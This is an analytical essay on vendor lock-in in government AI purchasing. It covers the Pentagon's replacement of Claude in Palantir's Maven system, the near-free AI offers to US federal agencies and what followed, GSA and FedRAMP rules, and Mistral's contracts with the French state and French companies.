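Suppose, as a rough guess, that retraining takes two days per person at $500 a day. Retraining 100,000 users would then cost $100 million, less than a tenth of the Maven contract's value. If each of the 179 feeds takes an engineer three months at $30,000 a month, that adds about $16 million. Even if both guesses are several times too low, the Pentagon could afford it. The harder problems are the time needed and the danger of running two half-complete systems while commanders are using one of them to fight.

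Palantir was the challenger in an earlier case that serves as a precedent. The Army had spent years and billions of dollars building its own intelligence platform, DCGS-A. Palantir sued, and in October 2016 a federal court found that the Army had broken the law by not properly considering commercial products. In March 2019, almost two and a half years after the judgment, Palantir won a contract to replace part of the system, which soldiers in the field had already been asking for an alternative to.

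### Taking Claude out

Replacing the model went faster, though not as fast as the technology alone would allow. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported in March that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software. A source close to the company told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping the models was simple. The slow work was undoing every connection, getting the replacement through security review and changing users' habits. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

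The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude in the opening weeks of the Iran war, just after banning it. In early June it was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, told reporters that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago", as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

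Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of BBC reporting, cites former officials and contractors who contradict this, saying that Claude remained in use until late September, including for operations against Iran. It reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the end-of-August deadline. Most of these people spoke anonymously, while Michael had an interest in defending the transition. Perhaps both accounts are partly right, and new models handled most Maven work while a few workflows that were hard to move stayed on Claude. On October 5 an official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Replacing Claude in Maven therefore took between about four and seven months.

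Less is known about what the military lost. Michael said Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reason to describe the change favorably, and Michael offered no measurement of errors before and after it. Kahn worried about errors that would be hard to see. Models fail in different ways, and people who have learned to catch Claude's mistakes may trust its successor where they shouldn't.

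The swap clearly did not drive people off the platform. Maven's user count doubled between January and September, mostly because of the war, while Palantir was changing the underlying model.

The next change of model should be quicker because several models are now on the classified networks. Much of the delay came from having no approved substitute there in February, and Michael complained that he could not simply "turn on a few other models". He has since called it a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever makes it, because the leader changes so often.

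### Savings now, dependence later

The Army argues that consolidating purchases into one contract gives it volume discounts, avoids resellers' markups and gets software to soldiers sooner. The U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition* estimates savings of up to $5.3 billion over the life of its first enterprise contracts, but that figure is a maximum and covers several suppliers. Stanley also favours renting software in general, because the supplier bears the burden of development and the department can keep adjusting the product during the licence. Buying a platform that works with existing systems is also better than building another DCGS-A.

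Critics cited in *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) worry that one contractor will control data systems the military cannot do without, with consequences for security, oversight and the ability to connect other products. There is a price risk as well. If leaving costs S and the buyer expects to use the replacement for T years, the incumbent can charge up to roughly

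S / T

a year more than an equally good rival before the buyer gains by moving. With S at $500 million and T at five years, that is $100 million a year. The Army's catalogue prices hold this back for as long as the agreement lasts. The bill would come at renewal, or on new products outside the catalogue, and by then S will probably have grown. Savings in the early years are therefore weak evidence against lock-in. A seller who expects the customer to stay can afford to be generous at the start.

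Palantir began pandemic work for England's National Health Service in March 2020 on a contract worth £1, and paid work followed. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to supply its Federated Data Platform, which joins up hospital data on matters such as waiting lists and operating theatres, for up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England stresses that it controls the data and that Palantir may use it only on instruction. Those terms address privacy, but they do little for a hospital that has rebuilt its scheduling around the platform and later wants to leave.

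The Swiss army declined to buy Palantir's software. Its staff assessed the software in 2024 and advised against buying it, in a report that journalists at the magazine Republik and the research collective WAV revealed in December 2025. The assessors could not rule out American authorities gaining access to the data, and they feared the army would need Palantir's specialists to keep the system running in a crisis. Palantir disputes that its software exposes customers' data in this way. The company's American ownership, which helps it win secret work from the US government, counted against it in Switzerland. Timing may also have mattered, because the Swiss army had no Palantir software to give up, whereas the NHS had been using Palantir for more than three years when it made its choice.

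### The model or the platform

The evidence from the Pentagon suggests that Palantir's platform is better protected from competition than the models that run on it. Anthropic's was the only frontier model in the system, users liked it, and a war made any disruption dangerous, yet the department replaced it within about seven months. Replacing Maven, which now extends to supply and budgeting, would mean redoing the connections, training and approvals together.

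Palantir's hold on the military depends on models remaining interchangeable. An unnamed official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites, credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. If one developer pulled far ahead of the others, it could demand a larger share of that gain's value from Palantir, or sell the Pentagon a platform of its own. Better coding models also lower the cost of leaving Palantir by making connectors and small applications cheaper to rebuild, though they do much less to reduce the costs of accreditation and retraining.

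The Pentagon could also own more of this layer itself. Its GenAI.mil portal now offers Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). So far the portal is a poor substitute for Palantir's software. One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems, and blamed the lack of any way to build agents, reach the models from other programs or use AI in the inbox. Those connections are much of what Palantir charges for. Until the department builds them, it has little bargaining power over Palantir. In February it gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms, but the same threat to Palantir would put at risk the map its own commanders use to run operations.

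## One-dollar AI offers to US federal agencies

Few civilian agencies need AI on secret networks. Since August 2025 they have been able to buy ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a dollar or less, and no rule kept other American companies out of this business. The suppliers charged almost nothing to win customers, presumably hoping that agencies whose staff had got used to an assistant would keep it at a higher price.

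### The offers

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. Its Multiple Award Schedule is a catalogue from which agencies can order at prices GSA has already negotiated. In 2025 GSA started OneGov, a programme to bargain with software makers for the whole government instead of leaving each agency to deal with a reseller.

GSA put ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the schedule on August 5, 2025, and OpenAI announced its $1 offer a day later, according to Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). The schedule price had been $191 per user a year. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 and would pay $1 under the offer, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Within weeks, other suppliers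 matched or undercut OpenAI's price.

| Supplier | First price | Length | What the agency got |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | One year | ChatGPT Enterprise, 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, training |
| Anthropic | $1 | One year | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, open to all three branches of government |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | One year | Gemini for Government, plus 20% off Google's own cloud services |
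| xAI | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | Grok 4 models and help from xAI engineers |
| Microsoft | No extra charge | One year | The Copilot assistant, for agencies on its top subscription, G5 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | 18 months | An AI search tool |
| Meta | Free | No end date | Llama open-weight models, which an agency must run itself |

Accounts of Anthropic's price differ. FedScoop, a government technology trade publication, described it in 2026 as $1 per user. Either way, the price was far below the cost of serving regular users.

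### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Microsoft had made agencies a similar offer four years earlier. After Russian hackers got into several federal agencies through SolarWinds software, President Biden asked technology executives for help, and in August 2021 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. In November 2024 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had then let agencies upgrade to G5, which includes its advanced security tools, free for a limited time, and had sent consultants to install it. Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to find it too much trouble to go back. The newsroom also reported that when the free period ended, many agencies, including the military services, began paying for the upgrade, and some dropped competing security products.

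In 2022, Microsoft's list price for the commercial equivalent of G5 was $57 per user a month, compared with $36 for the tier below. At those prices, an agency with 100,000 users would pay about $25 million more a year for the higher tier. Large government customers negotiate discounts, so the real figure was probably lower.

Microsoft replied that its only goal had been to meet an urgent request from the administration to improve agencies' security. It said it had complied with the law and agencies were free to choose other suppliers afterwards. Both accounts can be true, since the agencies did need better security, and an agency that had just rebuilt its defences around one company's tools had little wish to do it again.

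Microsoft also had an advantage that no AI developer had in 2025, because the agencies already ran their email and documents on its software and no competitor could offer the same upgrade. It used that position again when it gave Copilot free to agencies that had moved to G5.

### When selling below cost pays

A free year is an investment. It pays if

r × m × T > c

where c is the cost of serving one worker for the free year, r the share of workers whose agencies stay, m the yearly profit on each of them afterwards and T the number of years they stay.

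If c is $60 (an invented figure) and the supplier can later charge the old $191, the profit is $131 a year, or $393 over three years. The giveaway then pays for itself if the supplier keeps about 15% of the workers, a threshold low enough that nearly any supplier would make the offer.

The calculation changes if an equally good rival will sell at its cost of $60 and moving a worker to it would cost the agency $150 in retraining and rebuilt files. As with Palantir, the first supplier can add no more to its price than the cost of leaving, which is $50 a year over three years. Each worker it keeps is now worth $150, and it must keep 40% of the workers to break even.

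If three suppliers each give the same worker a free year, they spend $180 in total to win a customer worth $150. The winner gains $90 and the other two lose $60 each. The winner may do worse, because a worker who has used all three products for a year has little to learn when switching. If the cost of switching falls to $45, the winner can charge only an extra $15 a year and never recovers its $60.

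The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer called this pricing pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". When sellers compete for customers at the start, the early discounts offset some or all of the later overcharge. But an agency that gets one cheap year followed by ten expensive ones must still find the money in its later budgets.

Federal purchasing rules call this practice "buying-in", which means bidding below expected cost in order to raise the price later or win follow-on work at inflated prices. Contracting officers are supposed to guard against it, for instance by getting a price for the later years at the outset. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that agencies should settle terms while the offers lasted. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she says she thinks these products may not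 create technical lock-in, but that behavioural lock-in already exists because people keep their projects and habits in one assistant and don't want to move.

The example above also leaves out some reasons to give a product away. A worker who never opens the assistant costs the supplier almost nothing, and having many federal customers helps the supplier sell to states and companies. The offer could therefore make sense even if the supplier does not expect to lock in any customers.

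### What happened when the first year ended

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were all due to end on September 30, 2026. By May, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov's AI offers, giving about 3.4 million people access. Far fewer may have used the tools. OpenAI counted over a million government users, including state and local employees.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all renewed, but on different terms. OpenAI switched to charging by consumption, with tokens at half price. GSA describes a 27-month agreement with no minimum order that is also open to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI also waived a $15 monthly fee per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic extended its old price by a month and then offered 40% off tokens, also with no minimum (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic,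 touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its $0.47 price twice, most recently to February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). xAI's original term runs until March 2027.

Google's offer was still nearly free, so OpenAI and Anthropic had reason not to raise prices far. But Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA official, said in August that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). She also said some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA.

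Agencies' bills are now hard to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency of 1,000 people pays half of OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. An ordinary user whose model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 a month would cost $96 a year. A programmer whose AI agents read 100 million and write five million a month would cost $3,900 a year. With 950 ordinary users and 50 programmers, the agency would pay about $286,000 a year, two-thirds of it for the programmers. It would have paid $191,000 at the old schedule price. With only ordinary users, it would pay about half the old price.

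GSA says its AI agreements have saved $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each employee with access, which is the old price of two ChatGPT subscriptions. The agreements saved that much only if agencies would otherwise have bought the same amount of AI at full price, and they almost certainly would not have.

The clearest sign of dependence came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On October 19, 2026, it announced that it would extend its Claude service without a competition while it prepared one. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) lists the needs that the department said only Claude could meet, including chat, drafting and summarising, which ChatGPT and Gemini also offer. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence and doubted that the inconvenience of switching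 justified skipping a competition.

The same department had already shown that it could switch models when it had to. After President Trump ordered agencies off Anthropic's products in February, the department's Food and Drug Administration began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. But an ordinary renewal gives an agency little reason to switch. The notice covers a limited period, and the department plans to choose several suppliers afterwards, so Anthropic may have gained only some extra months.

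### FedRAMP

Civilian agencies, like military offices, must formally accept the security risk of each cloud service they use. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, lets them reuse one security review instead of each doing its own.

On the traditional route, the supplier first decides whether its service will handle data of low, moderate or high sensitivity. It builds and documents the required safeguards, more than 300 of them at the moderate level, and pays an accredited assessor to test them. An agency must sponsor the service and sign the first authorisation. The FedRAMP office then reviews the file and lists the service publicly. After that, the supplier reports on its security every month. The process often took a year or more and cost from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Finding a sponsor could be the hardest step, because few agencies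 want to do this work for a product they don't yet use.

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and lets suppliers apply without a sponsor. The goal was to authorise services within weeks. That August, GSA also began prioritising AI assistants. FedRAMP said in mid-2025 that its own final review on the traditional route took about five weeks, down from more than a year. That figure excludes the supplier's engineering and testing, so the reform has probably cut waiting time more than cost.

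An authorised supplier can sell to a second agency with little extra work, while an unauthorised one may have to ask the agency to wait. Larger suppliers can also spread the cost of authorisation over more users. If authorisation costs $2 million, a supplier with a million federal users spends $2 on each, while one with 10,000 spends $200 on each, more than ChatGPT's old yearly price.

The barrier is lower for a supplier the government wants. ChatGPT Enterprise had no FedRAMP authorisation when the $1 offer began, so GSA issued its own approval for agencies to use it. A start-up can't count on that treatment or easily afford to give its product away to every agency. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business in October 2026, more than a year after OpenAI's, as Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*.

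### Rules against lock-in

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It told agencies to protect themselves against lock-in by asking suppliers for portable data and models, clear pricing and help passing knowledge to government staff. It also told them to favour AI developed and produced in the United States. The memorandum applied to purchases that agencies opened from about six months later, after the first one-dollar offers.

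In March 2026 GSA proposed a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have made much of this policy binding. Suppliers would have had to let agencies export their data, including chat histories and custom knowledge bases, in formats other systems could read. They would also have had to give agencies at least 30 days to try a major new model before withdrawing the old one. The draft banned all foreign AI and required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", nearly the same term Anthropic had just refused to accept from the Pentagon.

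GSA softened its proposed AI contract clause in June after suppliers objected. The clause would require contractors to "maximize" their use of models from American companies free of foreign control, and would limit the government's licence to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The final version of the clause took effect on October 19. It prevails over a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government can also suspend use of a model at any time, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements on to developers of fully open models, which publish their training data and code as well as their weights.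 This exception does not cover open-weight models.

More than 230 companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open-weight models help users avoid lock-in (cited in Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Most of them also sell products that work with open models. GSA worries that a foreign developer could hide unwanted behaviour in the weights, where inspection might not find it. But the clause is likely to cause the most trouble for small American firms that build on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's because they can't afford to train their own.

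Data exports would help an agency leave its supplier, but they would not remove the habits Tillipman describes. An agency could keep those habits from tying it to one company by having staff use two or three assistants from the start. If it pays by the token with no minimum order, unused assistants cost nothing, so it can afford to offer more than one.

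## Mistral and its French state and industrial customers

A French ministry that wants a large general-purpose model from a French company has little choice but Mistral AI, whereas American agencies can choose among several domestic developers. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. No law reserves French contracts for it, but it benefits because officials want to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers and hardly any other European company trains models of this kind. It now promises control to manufacturers and banks as well as to the state.

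### From free models to paid control

Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under a licence that let anyone use, change and resell it. The model won a following among developers but brought in little money, since companies could use it without paying. In February 2024 Mistral released a bigger model, Mistral Large, without publishing its weights, and began selling access through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft also invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because Mistral had recently lobbied for lighter AI rules by arguing that Europe needed its own alternative to the American companies.

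Mistral has since gone back to publishing the weights of its main models. Customers can install a model on their own servers and pay Mistral to tune it, build assistants on it and maintain it, sometimes with Mistral's engineers working in their offices. The shipping group CMA CGM agreed in April 2025 to spend €100 million over five years on work of this kind, with a Mistral team at its Marseille headquarters. This is closer to Palantir's business than to OpenAI's. CMA CGM could download another open model in an afternoon, but it would have to redo the connections to its own records.

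Customers without suitable servers can rent Mistral's. In March 2026 seven banks lent the company $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). That is about $60,000 a chip, which presumably includes the surrounding hardware. Mistral has also secured 96 megawatts at Fouju, south-east of Paris, and expects to start operating there in early 2028.

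In August Mistral introduced European Compute Units, a scheme that pools companies' long-term commitments so that the capacity gets built. These commitments make data centres easier to finance, but a company that signs up for years of computing gives up some of the freedom to leave that drew it to Mistral.

### What the buyer gains and gives up

American companies can also offer models that run on the buyer's own machines, where no foreign government can switch them off. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia have published open weights, and Microsoft sells a version of Azure that works without an outside connection.

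But an American supplier cannot guarantee new versions of its models, or continued engineering work on existing ones, because the US government can forbid both. This risk became a sales argument for Mistral after the US decided in June 2026 to limit foreign access to two Anthropic models. *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* (Landauro and Howcroft) reports that Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, said politics had already affected access to AI and that customers should protect their supply.

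Mistral's legal position is good, but the CLOUD Act can reach a European company that does enough business in the United States. Bergqvist says Mistral's growth is particularly strong in Asia and North America. The law hardly matters to customers that host the model themselves, because Mistral holds none of their data. Customers that rent Mistral's servers run a small legal risk, which grows as Mistral sells more in America.

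Buyers who choose Mistral give up capability. On its release in December 2025, Mistral Large 3 ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote between two answers. That ranking is a year old, and these votes reward answers that people like in ordinary conversation. But the leading open-weight models are still Chinese, and Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. Mistral's gap is therefore at least four months, and probably a good deal longer. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* describes the company's latest fundraising as an answer to doubts that it was falling "impossibly behind".

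A buyer that only wanted an open model on its own servers could install a stronger Chinese one for free. Mistral therefore needs customers to distrust Chinese weights as well as American law, and ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* notes that it positions itself against both.

How much the gap costs depends on the work. A model a year behind the frontier can summarise a report or extract figures from an invoice about as well as its owner needs. It will do noticeably worse at long programming jobs or at finding security flaws. Suppose that a company gains G a year per worker from using the stronger American model, that it has a probability p each year of losing access, and that losing access would cost it L per worker. The company should prefer Mistral if

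p × L > G

If G is €200 and L is €2,000, both invented figures, Mistral is the better choice only if the company thinks a cut-off is at least 10% likely in any year. The company could also use the American model and keep Mistral ready as a spare. If the spare costs €30 a year per worker and reduces the loss from a cut-off to €500, this is the best of the three options when p is between 2% and 34%. Most private companies would probably put the risk somewhere in that range, so for them Mistral is worth only a small contract.

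If an army can't let a foreign company handle its secret plans, it can't use that company's model for them, even if the model is stronger and access is reliable. A backup supplier wouldn't remove the risk of disclosure. Mistral's protection from competition should therefore be strongest in defence.

### The agreement with the armed forces

France's Ministry of the Armed Forces notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on December 16, 2025, and announced it on January 8, 2026. A framework agreement sets the terms on which many offices can place orders. According to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), this one is open to the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and affiliated public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry's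 AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement.

The ministry did not disclose the agreement's value, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, and its announcement described no competition. Mistral had a head start whatever the procedure, because the two sides already had a cooperation protocol dating from the time of the Ministère des Armées' March 2025 press release, *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche*.

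The ministry probably pays Mistral modest sums. Army Recognition puts the ministry's AI funding at €130 million in the 2024 budget and expects it to double by the end of the current military spending law. If Mistral received a tenth of the doubled amount, it would get €26 million a year. The contract can still be worth more to Mistral than the payments, since a bank's security officer will be reassured that the French army uses the same supplier.

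Mistral installs its models on France's own infrastructure and tunes them on defence data, and its scientists and engineers help the French defence ministry, according to Defense Mirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems*. By October 2026 the ministry was using Mistral to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions, and in Pendragon, a unit of military robots, according to Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*.

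Tuning on secret data makes Mistral harder to replace. A rival without access to that data can offer only an untuned model, which will look worse in any comparison until the ministry grants access and pays for the same work again. The French arms procurement agency, the DGA, seems aware of this general problem. *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (La Lettre, 2026) reports that the agency has begun reviewing its contract clauses to force suppliers to build open systems that can integrate AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. For now this helps Mistral by opening weapons and command systems that large contractors such as Thales might have kept to themselves, but later it could help a rival replace Mistral.

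The ministry has not insisted on French suppliers at every level. For Asgard, the supercomputer on which it runs AI on classified data, it chose a consortium of Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise over the French manufacturer Atos. In an interview with the Ministère des Armées, AMIAD's director had presented the machine as a long-term guarantee of sovereignty. That claim is defensible, because a computer inside a French fortress with no outside connection gives its maker little leverage once it is running. The same reasoning would also justify installing an American open-weight model on it.

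### Ten thousand civil servants, perhaps 5.7 million

The civilian state has made larger promises but has so far bought little. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes a partnership that will equip 10,000 civil servants with Mistral's assistant and eventually aims to reach all 5.7 million public employees. At a hypothetical price of €5 per employee per month, supplying all of them would bring in €342 million a year, roughly 40% of the annual revenue Mistral hopes to reach by the end of 2026.

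Under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), the finance ministry gave the state's digital directorate, DINUM, at most €129,849.19 towards a trial of Mistral's commercial models until June 2026. The models ran on dedicated servers from Outscale, a French cloud company that holds SecNumCloud, the state's strictest cloud security certificate. The ministry wanted to learn what its staff used before deciding what to buy from mid-2026.

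French universities are also trying Mistral before they open a competition for suppliers. A presentation from Aix-Marseille Université (2026) describes a Mistral trial whose results will feed into a framework agreement for sovereign generative AI, with one or more suppliers. Like the one-dollar offers in the United States, these trials give one company a year to get users accustomed to its product before any competition opens. But the French buyers ran their trials partly to write better requirements, and a framework with several suppliers would leave the universities free to switch between them.

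### What companies bought, and why

150sec names Airbus, ASML and HSBC among Mistral's customers. Sovereignty plays a different part in each case.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's September 2025 funding round and became its main shareholder with about 11%, according to Reuters' *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). The two companies also agreed to use Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations. ASML said publicly that it wanted better tools for its customers and joint research. Control probably also mattered to ASML, whose designs are among the most closely guarded in Europe, but it did not present the deal as a matter of sovereignty.

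Airbus has the clearest security motive. It builds military aircraft, and in late 2025 it said it wanted a European cloud for its most sensitive applications because some of the information matters to national security. It signed an agreement with Mistral covering aeronautics in May 2026 and extended it to cybersecurity in November, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). The extension is a better sign of satisfaction than the first agreement, since Airbus had six months to judge the results before extending it.

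HSBC signed a multi-year deal in December 2025 to run Mistral's commercial models on its own systems. The bank cited time savings on financial analysis, translation and document-heavy lending. It is a British bank with most of its business in Asia, so a French supplier is foreign to it too. The deal lets HSBC keep client records in-house, which is a reason to choose a self-hosted model from any country.

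Some of Mistral's best-known customers are also shareholders, including ASML, BNP Paribas and CMA CGM. BNP Paribas has had access to all of Mistral's commercial models since 2024, and CMA CGM invested before it signed its €100 million contract. Shareholders have reasons to buy that other customers don't, so their contracts are weaker evidence of how buyers in general rate the product than Airbus's or HSBC's.

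Public bodies outside France are also interested in Mistral. In September, the European Space Agency signed a letter of intent with the company, which commits neither side to spend anything, to explore uses in spacecraft engineering and Earth observation, on European infrastructure (Belfiore, 2026, *ESA et Mistral unissent leurs forces pour accélérer l'IA en Europe*).

### Revenue and the €3 billion round

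Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft in September that Mistral was on track for $1 billion (about €860 million) of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. This is management's own figure. Annual recurring revenue is usually the latest month's subscription and contract income multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it exceeds what the company has earned over the year. Mistral has more than 125 large customers, so at that level they would pay at most about $8 million a year each on average.

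Mistral has not published the share of its revenue that comes from governments, but the French figures above suggest that it is small. If defence brings in €26 million and the civilian trials almost nothing, the French state would account for about 3% of the revenue target. Foreign governments and state-owned companies would raise the public share, perhaps by a lot. Still, Mistral appears to earn most of its revenue from private customers, and the French state's preference protects only a small part of that revenue from competition.

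In the same month Mistral raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026), the co-leads were the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity, and the new shareholders included the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock. The valuation is about 24 times the revenue that Mistral hopes to be earning by December, so the investors must expect it to sell far beyond the French state.

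Even so, €3 billion is about what Anthropic spends on computing in a month. Mistral can't match that alone, so it needs someone else to help pay for its data centres.

### American partners

On July 21 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe (Dastin, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*). Azure customers will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres. In return, Microsoft offers Mistral's models in its tools for building AI applications, and customers can run them on Azure systems in their own buildings. The companies will also pursue customers together, and the new capacity will use thousands of Nvidia's latest chips, according to their press release, *Microsoft and Mistral expand strategic partnership* (2026).

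The deal gives Mistral a large customer before it has finished the buildings, which makes them easier to finance. Microsoft took no new stake under the deal and did not invest in the September round, so it gained no extra votes. Mistral can also point out that it, not Microsoft, decides where the machines are located and who operates them.

Mistral's computing business now depends on one American customer, whose plans could change at renewal or under pressure from Washington. Microsoft can also now meet a European buyer's demand for sovereign AI with Mistral's own model. A hospital that already runs on Microsoft software may find it easier to add Mistral through Azure than to sign with Mistral directly. Microsoft would then control the connections and permissions, and staff would be accustomed to its software, as they are to Palantir's at the Pentagon, while Mistral would be one model in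 a catalogue. The legal benefit may also shrink, because an American order to Microsoft could plausibly reach an Azure customer's data if Microsoft's service controls it, even when the data sits in a Mistral building.

Nvidia is harder for Mistral to avoid. It makes the 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel and those in the Microsoft agreement. It is also a shareholder and increased its stake in September, according to Euronews (2026). La Clé Publique argues that sovereignty means keeping enough alternatives to be able to choose, and that renting nearly all one's computing from foreign cloud companies would be much worse than importing chips. That seems right for the machines already installed, which would keep working if relations with the United States worsened. But Mistral plans to reach a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, and an American export restriction could stop that expansion.

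Mistral's foreign shareholders are a smaller problem than they look. Samsung, Nvidia, BlackRock and the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz own minority stakes, which do not ordinarily let them direct the company's work or read its customers' files. But such investors often negotiate vetoes over a sale or a new share issue, and a group of them acting together could have a say in who ends up owning Mistral.

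### Where French preference runs out

French public bodies still buy a great deal from American companies. In July 2026 a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence put public spending on software from non-European suppliers at about €1.5 billion a year, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. That is nearly twice Mistral's revenue target. The inquiry especially criticized the state's decision to entrust the national health data platform to Microsoft, which the state has only recently begun to reverse. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, turned to Palantir after the Paris attacks of 2015 and renewed its contract in December 2025.

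The inquiry also found a counterexample in the Gendarmerie, the military police force, which switched its systems to free software in the 2000s. Fewer than 2% of its workstations still have Microsoft Office. Price and persistence can evidently lead a large organisation to change its software, though the Gendarmerie's switch took years and did not require it to give up a frontier AI model.

The disadvantage of refusing American tools is greatest in cybersecurity. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, which sells a competing product, told the inquiry in May that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos model scan its code, because the resulting dependency would be almost impossible to reverse. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* adds that he thought Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same vulnerabilities. The evidence is against this view, since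 Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were still six or seven months behind in hacking ability.

His warning about secrecy is better founded. A foreign company that scans the army's code learns where the army is weak, and it answers to a foreign government. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy recalled the dilemma over Palantir but conceded that a tool able to find flaws before attackers do would protect citizens. A compromise would be to use the American model on ordinary public systems and keep it away from military code. Meanwhile, the EU was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their best cybersecurity models.

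Mistral's nationality can also count against it. Mistral, Thales and the engine maker Safran are among the partners in Arcadia, a French programme for military command and control, the systems commanders use to follow a battle and give orders. In October, Arcadia failed to win European funding. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the successful bids each brought together around ten manufacturers from several countries, while Arcadia was, for the time being, "too typically French".

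European defence money is partly meant to make national industries work together, and the European Defence Fund normally requires partners from at least three countries. Arcadia could come back with German or Italian partners, and the phrase "for the time being" leaves that possible. But a Polish or German general has a milder version of the worry about depending on Paris that a French general has about depending on Washington. As each government applies the French argument to itself, the protected market splits into smaller national ones. A European champion would need other governments to treat a French company as one of their own, and the Arcadia decision suggests that they don't yet do so in command systems.

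### One promise for Riyadh, another for Brussels

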